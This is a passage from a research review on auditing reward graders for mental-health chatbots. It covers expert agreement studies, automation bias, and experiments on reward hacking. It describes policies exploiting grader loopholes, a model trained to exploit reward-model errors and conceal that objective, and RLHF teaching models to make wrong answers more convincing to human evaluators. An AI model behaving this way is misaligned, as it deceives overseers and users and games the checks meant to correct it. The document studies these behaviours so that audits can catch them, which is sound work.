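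Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with a small policy, seven language-model graders and 14 known patterns of worthless answers. The starting policy almost never produced these patterns, so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data at controlled rates. The policy exploited a loophole in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-acceptance rate in only 6 and the highest starting frequency in only 2. In six further runs with only two planted patterns, the first pattern exploited again had the higher exposure every time.

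The researchers also repeated four runs with one pattern blocked. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of them. In the two runs where they blocked the pattern that had previously come first, the policy exploited another one with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps, so removing one loophole was not enough to protect these graders.

Exploitation occurred only on difficult problems, where an accepted exploit scores well above the rest of its GRPO group. An accepted exploit's effect on training was about 2.6 times as strong on these problems as on the easy ones. This supports sampling conversations for audit by their margin over their group as well as by their overall score.

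Auditors who compare only the first and last checkpoints could also miss an exploit that was replaced during training. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, a second exploit had replaced the first by the end of training.

People had only a small part in this study, and none of them had to discover an exploit by reading responses. Two annotators labelled 150 responses to check the software that recognised the patterns, and a blind review of 200 responses checked the software that marked the answers.

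To apply this to conversations, experts could rate a sample of early conversations that contain a suspected exploit, such as hollow comfort, and estimate how often the grader rewards it by mistake. They could use the logs to measure how common the exploit is. Both figures would help auditors decide which suspected exploits to investigate first, but Lyu and colleagues have tested the prediction only on mathematics. The method also can't identify an exploit that nobody has thought to list.

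### People searching for an unknown flaw

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, had people look for a flaw without a list to work from. They first trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 supposed errors in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Further training taught it to conceal this objective.

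Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained to behave. To succeed, they had to identify the objective and more than 90% of the errors. Three teams had access to the model's internal workings and to samples of its training data, including about 10,000 reinforcement-learning episodes from the highest-scoring 25%. These teams found the key evidence after 1.5, 10 and 31 person-hours. The fourth team could only query the model, and failed after more than 70 hours.

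The three teams succeeded by finding the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 texts in a separate sample of training data, rather than by studying the high-scoring episodes. Two teams used tools for examining the model's internal features. The third prompted the model to reveal suspicious terms to search for. That team had also noticed fictional names in a high-scoring episode, and searching for them led to one of the documents. Marks and colleagues regard this overlap as an accident of how they generated the text. A real training run is unlikely to contain documents that explain its grader's faults, so these results provide little evidence about how well people can find such faults by reading top-scoring conversations.

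The game shows that noticing strange behaviour is easier than explaining it. One team saw that the model sometimes added a film recommendation to an unrelated answer. Some teams lost time searching for coded messages in the needless facts and figures it inserted. Low-scoring episodes could have helped the teams see which habits were associated with high rewards, but the reinforcement-learning sample contained none.

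Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. Two prompting methods had drawn information about the errors from the original model in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, but they almost never worked on the new one. Sheshadri and colleagues did not repeat the game with human teams, but their training data pair high-reward and low-reward responses to the same prompts, so researchers could use them to test human readers directly. One group of reviewers could read only the high-reward responses and another could read both, and researchers could count the known errors each group identified. CHERRL's public environment could supply responses from different checkpoints to test whether reviewers can also tell when a fault began.

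## Rating studies of how far experts agree

Clinicians who read the same chatbot reply often disagree about how good it is, but they agree much more on whether it did something specific, such as asking a person at risk about suicidal thoughts. Agreement matters because real training conversations contain no planted flaw with a known answer, so auditors have only the reviewers' judgments to go by. Four studies from 2026 measured how consistent such judgments are. None selected its material by training reward, so they test an assumption behind the audit rather than the audit itself.

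### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is the share of cases in which two reviewers reach the same verdict, but chance can make it high. Two reviewers who each pass 80% of conversations at random will agree on 68% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The clinicians in OpenAI's review agreed 71% to 77% of the time. At 74% agreement, kappa would be 0.48 if each clinician had passed half of the responses, but only 0.19 if each had passed 80%.

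Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of reviewers and for numerical scales:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same conversation, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative if ratings of the same conversation differ more than random ones do.

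The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) divides the variance of numerical ratings into three parts. One comes from real differences between conversations, one from differences in the reviewers' strictness, and the rest from everything else, including inconsistency. For a single rating,

$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{conv}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{conv}} + \sigma^2_{\text{strict}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

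ICC(2,k) measures the reliability of the average of $k$ reviewers' ratings. Its formula divides the last two variances by $k$, so the average is more reliable than a single rating.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies to invented messages about mental health. The messages covered problems from suicidal thoughts to ADHD and varied in severity and directness. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 of the replies.

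The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. Then each independently rated every reply on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it.

| Factor | ICC, one rating | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
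| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

Jafari and colleagues follow the convention that an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of at least 0.60 is good. Every ICC for a single rating is poor, and none for the average of three ratings is good. Across all factors, the single-rating ICC was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variance in the ratings came from differences between the replies.

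The psychiatrists also disagreed more on some subjects than on others. Their ratings of replies about suicidal thoughts differed from each reply's mean rating by an average of 0.598 points, compared with 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 0.024 to 0.256. Jafari and colleagues conclude that suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, but their table shows a slightly higher figure for hallucinations, at 0.602. A safer conclusion is that disagreement was widest on suicidal thoughts, self-harm and hallucinations, and that the most and least contested subjects differed by about a seventh of a point.

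#### Three clinical orientations

After the ratings, Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that avoided harm even if they offered little therapeutic help. Psychiatrist B wanted replies that would keep a person talking and lead them to seek help, so a safe but cold reply counted as a failure. Psychiatrist C stressed cultural context and the limits of what a chatbot can know about its user. Their average ratings were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64, respectively.

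The difference was clearest on boundaries, the factor for how well a reply explains the chatbot's limits. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and said in the interview that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A rated 4.

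Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three psychiatrists disagreed because each applied a different but coherent and defensible philosophy of care, and that an average of their ratings does not represent any one psychiatrist's clinical judgment.

#### How strong the evidence for principled disagreement is

C's boundary ratings are the best support for this conclusion, since C applied a stated standard almost without exception. But the rubric may have caused part of the gap. It describes a 2 as a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 as one that clearly states the chatbot's role and recommends professional care when warranted. A reply that refers the user to a doctor but doesn't mention that it comes from an AI fits neither description. If the rubric had covered the disclaimer and the referral in separate questions, A and C might have agreed on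 whether each was present and differed only on how much the disclaimer matters.

Jafari and colleagues take the negative alpha for boundaries to mean that when one psychiatrist rated a reply high, the others systematically rated it low, but a difference in strictness can also make alpha negative. Suppose one reviewer rates four conversations 4, 5, 4 and 5, and another rates them 1, 2, 1 and 2. They rank the conversations identically, yet alpha for numerical ratings is −0.58 because their ratings of each conversation are three points apart. The ICC is slightly positive, at 0.07. The boundary ratings also have a negative alpha and a small positive ICC, which suggests that the psychiatrists' rankings weakly agreed while their standards were far apart.

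The harm ratings have a bigger problem. Psychiatrist C gave the highest average marks for both severity (4.73) and likelihood (4.78) of harm. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that C saw the most danger, and cite it as evidence of C's coherent outlook. In their printed rubric, however, 5 means no foreseeable harm, and their interpretation doesn't fit either way C could have used the scale. If C followed the rubric, C considered the replies safer than the other two psychiatrists did. If C reversed the scale, the ratings contain a measurement error.

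The study is also too small to separate the effect of clinical orientation from individual differences. Each orientation had one representative, and the three psychiatrists also differed in specialty and had 4, 13 and 8 years of experience. The researchers interviewed the psychiatrists after the ratings to look for explanations of the patterns they had found. Nobody rated the same reply twice, so the study can't measure how consistent each psychiatrist was. Psychiatrists can also disagree systematically because some are more lenient, even if they share a clinical philosophy.

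A stronger test would be to recruit several psychiatrists of each orientation and record their orientations before they rate anything. If the explanation is right, psychiatrists who share an orientation should agree more with one another than with those who don't, and each should rate the same replies similarly a few weeks later.

Rating single replies rather than whole conversations probably added to the disagreement. B pointed out that each rater has to imagine who will receive the reply, and two raters may imagine different people. A whole conversation fills in some of the missing detail, but Jafari and colleagues note that it could also give raters new things to disagree about. They present their result as proof that such disagreement can occur and call for replication with other panels.

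### Why other studies found more or less agreement

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, also found low agreement, using more raters. They ran 810 simulated conversations between nine chatbots and users with psychiatric vulnerabilities, and an AI judge scored the chatbots' behaviour. At first, the only human check on the judge was a psychiatrist on the research team. According to the study's *Peer Review File*, the team added 27 doctors after the editors and reviewers asked for broader validation.

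Each doctor saw single exchanges (one user message and the chatbot's reply) and rated the reply from 1 (safe and appropriate) to 10 (clearly harmful). For the 104 exchanges that at least two doctors rated, the ICC was 0.31. The correlation between two doctors was 0.41 after the researchers subtracted each doctor's average rating to remove differences in strictness. The researchers had sampled the exchanges about evenly from all ten levels of the judge's scores, so the exchanges were not too similar to tell apart. The doctors' backgrounds may better explain the low agreement, since none of the ten who reported a specialty was a psychiatrist.

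The psychiatrist on the team separately rated 270 whole conversations, and the ICC between these ratings and the AI judge's was 0.73. This compares one person with a model, so it doesn't show that two clinicians would agree on whole conversations. The psychiatrist had also helped write the simulated users' profiles and choose the risks the judge scored.

Agreement was lower still in *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (Hish, Nagendran and Compton, 2026). Ten psychiatrists rated answers from ChatGPT and a specialised model called MIND to 38 questions about the antidepressant escitalopram. Their only options were to agree, disagree or be unsure that each answer was satisfactory for accuracy, completeness and safety. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters rank the answers identically, was 0.110. Under the usual definition, ten raters ranking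 at random average 0.10, so this result is close to no agreement. The psychiatrists judged about 84% of each model's answers safe, which left few differences to rank.

Although individual psychiatrists agreed little with one another, their overall result was still informative. MIND scored higher than ChatGPT on all six criteria of an automated rubric, but the psychiatrists chose ChatGPT's answer in 57.6% of comparisons, even though they rated MIND's answers as more complete. Audits are meant to find this kind of conflict between a grader and experts, but ten raters are too few to show how psychiatrists in general would choose.

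The exception is a study of suicide risk, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026). Six clinicians rated 90 whole simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. The conversations ran to at most 20 turns, and the simulated users ranged from no suicide risk to immediate risk. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82).

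| Study | Material | Clinicians per item | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 360 single replies | 3 | Eight scales from 1 to 5 | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 104 single exchanges | 2 or 3 | One scale from 1 to 10 | ICC 0.31 |
| Hish and colleagues | 76 answers about one drug | 10 | Three options | W 0.11 |
| Bentley and colleagues | 90 whole conversations | 3 | Four categories, based on 30 specific items | Alpha 0.77 |

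These coefficients are not interchangeable, but differences in formulas can't explain such a wide gap between the last study and the others. The clinicians in that study had a much more concrete task. They used a 30-item form about particular behaviours, such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts. The most serious item that applied determined the rating for each of five dimensions. Bentley and colleagues also trained the clinicians beforehand, then checked their agreement and gave them feedback after every 30 conversations.

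Other features of the study may also have raised agreement. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that develops the benchmark under test, and may have shared habits that clinicians elsewhere don't. The conversations also varied widely, with 31% of ratings in the best category and 24% in the worst. The form filled in four dimensions automatically when the first found no risk, which could have inflated agreement, but removing those ratings made little difference. Because the studies differ in so many ways, they can't show how much of the higher agreement came from the form.

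All three clinicians gave the same rating in 336 of 450 cases (75%). When two of them disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm." This is probably because a single item on the form can decide the rating. A clinician who overlooks a missing safety question may find nothing else wrong and rate the case "best practice."

A form can't list an exploit that nobody has foreseen, so an audit also needs the reviewers' overall judgment, on which they are likely to agree less. Auditors should calculate agreement on the form's specific questions separately from agreement on the overall judgment.

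### Why agreement can look worse among top scores

Reviewers can be just as careful and still appear to agree less when they read only top-scoring conversations. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) depends on how much the conversations differ as well as on how consistent the reviewers are, and selecting conversations by score tends to make them more alike.

Suppose reviewers' inconsistency and differences in strictness add a variance of 0.5 to their ratings. If the quality of the conversations has a variance of 1.0 across the whole log, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1.0/1.5, or 0.67. If quality has a variance of only 0.2 among the top-scoring conversations, the ICC there is 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. The reviewers are equally accurate in both cases, and the difference between two ratings of the same conversation still has a standard deviation of one point.

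How much the variance shrinks depends on the grader. In the earlier example, where benefit and error were normally distributed with equal variance, the variance of benefit falls from 1 to about 0.55 within the top 1%. If experts rate benefit itself, the ICC would then be 0.52. Selection alone would reduce the variance to 0.2 only if the grader's scores correlated with benefit at about 0.94. Training can reduce the variance further by making the conversations more alike.

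Exploits that reviewers can recognise raise the ICC instead. Suppose a fifth of the conversations in the narrow tail are exploits that experts rate two points below the rest. The variance of quality then rises from 0.2 to 0.84, and the ICC from 0.29 to 0.63. A low ICC in the tail can therefore mean that the conversations are all about equally good, or that they contain faults the reviewers can't see.

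Kappa has the same weakness when faults are rare. If two independent reviewers each flag 60% of faulty conversations and 10% of sound ones, they agree on 67% of all conversations when half are faulty, and kappa is 0.27. When only 5% are faulty, they agree on about 80%, but kappa falls to 0.11 even though their skill has not changed.

Auditors can limit the confusion by calculating agreement over the whole sample, including conversations with middling and low scores, and by reporting how many points reviewers typically differ by. If they need reliable ratings within the tail, they can average ratings from more reviewers. In the narrow tail above, the average of five reviewers' ratings has a reliability of 0.67, the same as one reviewer's rating over the whole log.

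#### What noisy ratings do to the comparison with the grader

Inconsistent reviewers also make a good grader look less accurate than it is. Even if a grader measured quality perfectly, its correlation with a single reviewer's ratings could be at most the square root of that reviewer's reliability, which is 0.53 for an ICC of 0.29.

If two reviewers' ratings correlate at $r_{hh}$ and the grader's scores correlate with one reviewer's at $r_{gh}$, the grader's correlation with the opinion the reviewers share is roughly

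$$\frac{r_{gh}}{\sqrt{r_{hh}}}$$

In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the AI judge correlated with individual doctors at 0.49, and the doctors correlated with one another at 0.41. From these figures, the formula estimates the judge's correlation with the doctors' common view at 0.77. The judge seems to have followed that view fairly well, though the estimate of the doctors' agreement is based on only 104 exchanges. The correction can't reveal a mistake that the doctors and the judge share.

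### Combining three verdicts

When three reviewers check each conversation, auditors need a rule for when to count a conversation as faulty. Suppose each reviewer independently catches 60% of faulty conversations and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. The last two columns of the table show the results for 100 conversations, 20 of them faulty.

| Rule | Faulty conversations caught | Sound conversations flagged | Correct flags | False flags |
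|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 60% | 10% | 12 | 8 |
| Any of three | 94% | 27% | 19 | 22 |
| At least two of three | 65% | 3% | 13 | 2 |
| All three | 22% | 0.1% | 4 | 0 |

Requiring two of three reviewers to flag a conversation catches only slightly more faults than using one reviewer, and it takes three times the reading. Its advantage is that the flags are usually right. Accepting a flag from any one of the three finds nearly every fault, but more than half of the flagged conversations are sound. This rule suits a search for unknown exploits, where missing a fault is worse than checking a conversation again.

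Neither rule gives the true fault rate directly. In the example, 20% of the conversations are faulty, but the share flagged is 40% if any flag counts and 15% if a majority is required. If auditors know what share of faulty conversations a rule catches ($S$) and what share of sound ones it flags ($F$), they can correct the observed share $q$:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{q - F}{S - F}$$

For the majority rule, (0.152 − 0.028)/(0.648 − 0.028) gives back the true 20%.

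The figures in the table hold only if the reviewers miss faults independently, which is an optimistic assumption for people with similar training. Suppose half of the faults are obvious and each reviewer catches 95% of them, while the other half are subtle and each reviewer catches 25%. Each reviewer still catches 60% of faults on average, but the share caught by at least one of the three falls from 94% to 79%, and the share caught by a majority is 57%.

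Consistent differences in how strictly experts rate cause a separate problem. If a boundary rating of 2 counted as a flag in the psychiatrists' study, C alone would have flagged 92% of the replies. C would then decide nearly every case if one flag were enough, but would usually be overridden by a majority vote. A majority vote does not necessarily override the most qualified reviewer, however. In Bentley and colleagues' study, one of the three clinicians reviewing each conversation was a psychologist with a doctorate. The psychologist was outvoted in only 7 of the 113 two-to-one splits, compared with about 38 if all three had been equally likely to dissent.

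### Adjudication and separate ratings

Auditors can also discuss flagged conversations before reaching a verdict. Suppose any single flag sends a conversation to a meeting of the reviewers, who uphold 90% of correct flags and dismiss 80% of false ones. The audit would then catch 84% of faults and wrongly flag about 5% of sound conversations. The 90% and 80% rates are invented, and the four studies did not measure how well discussion performs.

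Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have helped their panel. The psychiatrists had already had a calibration session, and any agreement they reached after longer discussion might have measured how far they conformed to the group. If they disagreed because they had different philosophies of care, a psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible position to resolve it. Adjudication also assumes that there is a correct answer to find, but as psychiatrist B said, "There's no blood test for a good response."

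These objections are strongest for questions of value. For example, developers have to decide whether a chatbot should remind people that it is an AI, and reviewers can't settle that by re-reading the conversation. But reviewers also disagree when one of them misses a hint of self-harm or misunderstands the scale, and a short discussion can correct that. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that further calibration might have reduced the differences.

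Auditors can hold the discussion and still keep the original ratings, which show disagreement that an average can hide. An average of 3 may come from three reviewers who each gave a 3 and agree the conversation is mediocre, or from ratings of 5, 3 and 1, where one reviewer considers it excellent and another considers it harmful. In the second case, the developers should know who objected and why. If the objection is about a missing disclaimer, they can decide whether to require one and write the decision into the rubric.

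Jafari and colleagues recommend calculating reliability for each factor before combining any ratings, and averaging ratings only where reliability is adequate. They would also ask experts to describe their clinical approach before they start, to help others interpret their ratings, and would treat strong disagreement as a reason for more human oversight. These proposals follow from their findings, but the team has not tested them.

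Separate ratings also let auditors compare how each reviewer rates different groups of conversations. Suppose A gives middling conversations an average of 4.4 and top-scoring ones 4.0, B gives them 3.9 and 3.5, and C gives them 3.0 and 2.6. The three disagree about how good the conversations are, but each rates the top-scoring ones 0.4 points lower. Differences in strictness between reviewers don't affect that comparison, provided that each reviewer applies the same standard to both groups. If C had read mostly top-scoring conversations and A mostly middling ones, a pooled average would have exaggerated the difference. Auditors can prevent this by giving every reviewer the same mix of middling and top-scoring conversations.

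## Experiments on whether polished text misleads reviewers

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong if the same persuasive text has misled them all. Training a policy to score well with a grader may also make its writing more persuasive to the people who check the grader, because both can rate poor advice highly when it sounds confident or sympathetic. No published experiment appears to have tested this on clinicians reading top-scoring training conversations. Existing experiments test parts of the idea, some with lay reviewers and some with physicians.

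### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgments of a model's answers before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF usually grades answers with a reward model that imitates human ratings. In one task, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could count how often people accepted a wrong answer.

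For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They could consult the story and had three minutes per answer. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run their own tests. No clinicians took part. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

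The researchers trained the reading model against two graders. One had learned from human judgments of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, the reward depended only on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that the students usually wrote two or three simple tests.

| Task and grader | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that people accepted | Verdicts that were mistaken |
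|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific grader | 6.0 points | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 42.9% before, 58.5% after |
| Reading, general grader | 9.4 points | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% before, 47.9% after | 31.3% before, 45.7% after |

People approved of the trained model's answers more often, although the answers were barely more accurate. Reviewer sensitivity fell from 59% to 35% in the first reading experiment and from 70% to 52% in programming. The evaluators had not become careless, since the readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

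The evaluators' comments help explain the change. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but its inventions were sometimes nonsensical before training, and afterward they included statistics that sounded relevant. The trained model also contradicted itself less. In the programming task, the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test the students wrote, while the untrained model's typically failed the first test. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the resulting model misled people far less often.

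Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs could be misled in the same way. In the reading task, the time limit probably made reviewers easier to mislead. An average story is about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) long and would take around 15 minutes to read at a normal pace. Clinicians in an audit can read the whole conversation, but they can't check what the user says about events outside it.

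### The dispute over the training set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that the experiment used ordinary RLHF. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety research centre, supported their work. They had planned to build on the experiment, but when they ran its code, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, so they looked for the cause.

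They found that the code cut each story to its first 482 tokens. GPT-4o judged that for 88.6% of the training questions, the shortened story contained too little information to determine the answer. The grader received the question, both possible answers and the model's argument, but none of the story. Since the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the grader couldn't recognise it, training could teach the model little except how to sound right.

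Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three settings, the reading task with the general grader. They gave both the model and the grader the full story, which required a newer model that could handle longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and changed the grader's instructions. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% with training, whereas it had fallen from about 52% to 50% in the original set-up. They no longer found any reward hacking, which they defined as a rising training score with falling accuracy.

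In a further run, the critics cut the stories again and hid them from the grader, but kept the new model and instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, yet reward hacking by their definition did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but it can't be the only reason accuracy fell in the original set-up. In their summary, the critics attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but this comparison doesn't fully support that claim.

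The critics also did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues had claimed that training made wrong answers more convincing without making the model better at the task. The critics' model would fit that claim if its accuracy stayed near chance while its arguments became more persuasive, and only human evaluators could show whether that happened.

The programming result is less affected. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that experiment, but they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

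In a reply published with the critique, the original team say the graders' flaws were part of the design. They say they did not prompt the model to deceive people or reward it for doing so, and that they hid the story from the task-specific grader to imitate human judges who lack time to check a long text. They add that popular training software often cuts long inputs short. The critics object that the paper mentions neither restriction, and that human judges in the earlier work it followed had help, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

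The reading experiments are therefore poor evidence about how often ordinary training makes a model misleading. They are more relevant when the grader lacks the facts it needs, as graders of supportive conversations often do. If a user says that her sister ruined the wedding out of spite, neither the grader nor the policy can check whether that is true. A reply that warmly agrees with her may score well either way.

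### Lay and clinical readers of emotional support

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied this kind of agreement, which they call endorsement. A reply endorses when it adopts the user's view of why something happened or who behaved badly, as distinct from comforting the user or offering another way to see the situation. GPT-5.6 answered about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post in three ways: with no assigned role, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist.

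Both roles made the replies more comforting. The friend's replies endorsed the user's view more often and offered fewer alternatives, while the therapist's did the opposite. For example, the friend agreed with the user's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did.

The researchers then showed 94 US adults one post each, with all three replies. Participants rated the friend's replies 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78, a difference too small to matter by the standard the researchers set in advance. Participants also checked each reply for specific behaviours. Two clinically trained annotators from a counselling programme had independently checked 60 of the same replies without knowing which role had produced them.

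In 30 cases, both annotators found a form of endorsement in a reply. A majority of the lay raters detected it in only 18 of those cases (60%, 95% interval 42% to 75%). When both annotators agreed that it was absent, the lay majority also said so 86% of the time. The lay raters knew what to look for, so asking them only which reply they preferred would probably have revealed even less.

The clinical standard was uncertain, because the two annotators agreed only moderately on endorsement (weighted kappa 0.40, interval 0.04 to 0.64). The 60% figure includes only cases that both annotators recognised, which were probably the clearest, so lay readers may miss more of the subtle ones. Endorsement also isn't always a fault, since someone who has been treated unfairly may benefit from hearing it.

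Chi and colleagues treated the annotators' judgments as the reference, so their results can't show whether polished writing misled the annotators too. They also studied single replies and did not select them by training reward. The clearest implication for an audit is that lay approval can't replace a specific check for endorsement. Two language models given the same detailed rubric agreed fairly well with the annotators' average ratings (weighted kappas of 0.63 and 0.65), so a model may be able to help with that check.

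Clinical training gives experts some protection. *When AI Colludes* (Tahseen, 2026) describes how psychiatrists check a patient's account against their own observations, the medical history and other people's reports. Accepting an unreliable account without these checks is a clinical error called collusion. Reviewers who have only a transcript can't make most of these checks, although they can notice when the chatbot treats a doubtful interpretation as settled. Tahseen, a psychiatrist, says researchers still need to test whether involving clinicians in designing training data helps.

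### Physicians who received wrong advice

Most experiments with physicians concern automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, each with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

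The physicians who received the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. These averages include the three cases without errors, so if scores fell only in the other three, they fell there by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants used the advice, although it was optional.

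Advice can mislead physicians even when it contains no persuasive text. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms, each shown with a category supposedly suggested by AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

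The problem predates language models. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), reports that people defer more to recommendations that are harder to verify, and that non-specialists and junior trainees accept wrong advice more often.

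#### Length and format

Longer advice does not always mislead physicians more. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI help or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. The advice was either a short answer (63 words on average), a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons (209 words), or a step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis (189 words).

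Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no help, while the list of diagnoses had no clear effect. When GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong, the radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases with the list, 25% to 31% with the short answer and 30% with the step-by-step explanation. The two longer formats had very different results, so length alone can't explain why the radiologists followed bad advice. The step-by-step explanations may have given them reasoning to check.

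These rates are based on few cases, because GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20, depending on the format. It also made different mistakes in different formats. In the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, Spitzer and colleagues found no significant advantage for step-by-step explanations.

None of these experiments compared fluent advice with awkward advice that had the same content. The *Augmentation or erosion* review calls it plausible that confident language worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. The physicians were also using AI to reach a diagnosis, whereas an auditor's job is to find faults in the AI's text, which may make them more sceptical.

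### Defences that change what reviewers see

#### Hidden scores

The simplest defence is to hide the grader's score, as auditors already do to keep reviewers from looking for strengths. The mammogram experiment is good evidence for this, since a single suggested category swayed even experienced specialists. A score of 0.97 could similarly sway a clinician, especially if the grader has usually been right.

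Other automated information may help reviewers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, based on three language models from different families. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than those of the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

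Auditors can use both findings by showing the expert information in stages. The expert first rates the conversation before seeing any scores, and the auditors save that rating. The expert then reads criticism from models that played no part in training and may revise the rating. Auditors can compare the two ratings to see whether the criticism helped the expert notice a fault or led them to drop a correct objection. The grader's score should stay hidden throughout, because the audit is meant to test it.

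#### Paired conversations

Hiding the score doesn't make the conversation itself less persuasive, so auditors could show reviewers two conversations about the same scenario, one that scored very high and one that scored near the middle. GRPO produces several conversations per scenario, so the logs already contain such pairs. A reviewer might not notice that a chatbot asked no questions until they see what a good question revealed in the other conversation.

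Chi and colleagues showed lay participants three replies to the same post together. Participants correctly guessed which role had produced each reply 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, but still rated the replies about equally helpful. This is a reason for caution about side-by-side comparisons. Reviewers asked "Which conversation is better?" may simply choose the more polished one. A narrower question, such as which chatbot accepted more of the user's story without checking it, is more likely to reveal a difference. No one has yet tested whether seeing conversations in pairs helps clinicians find faults.

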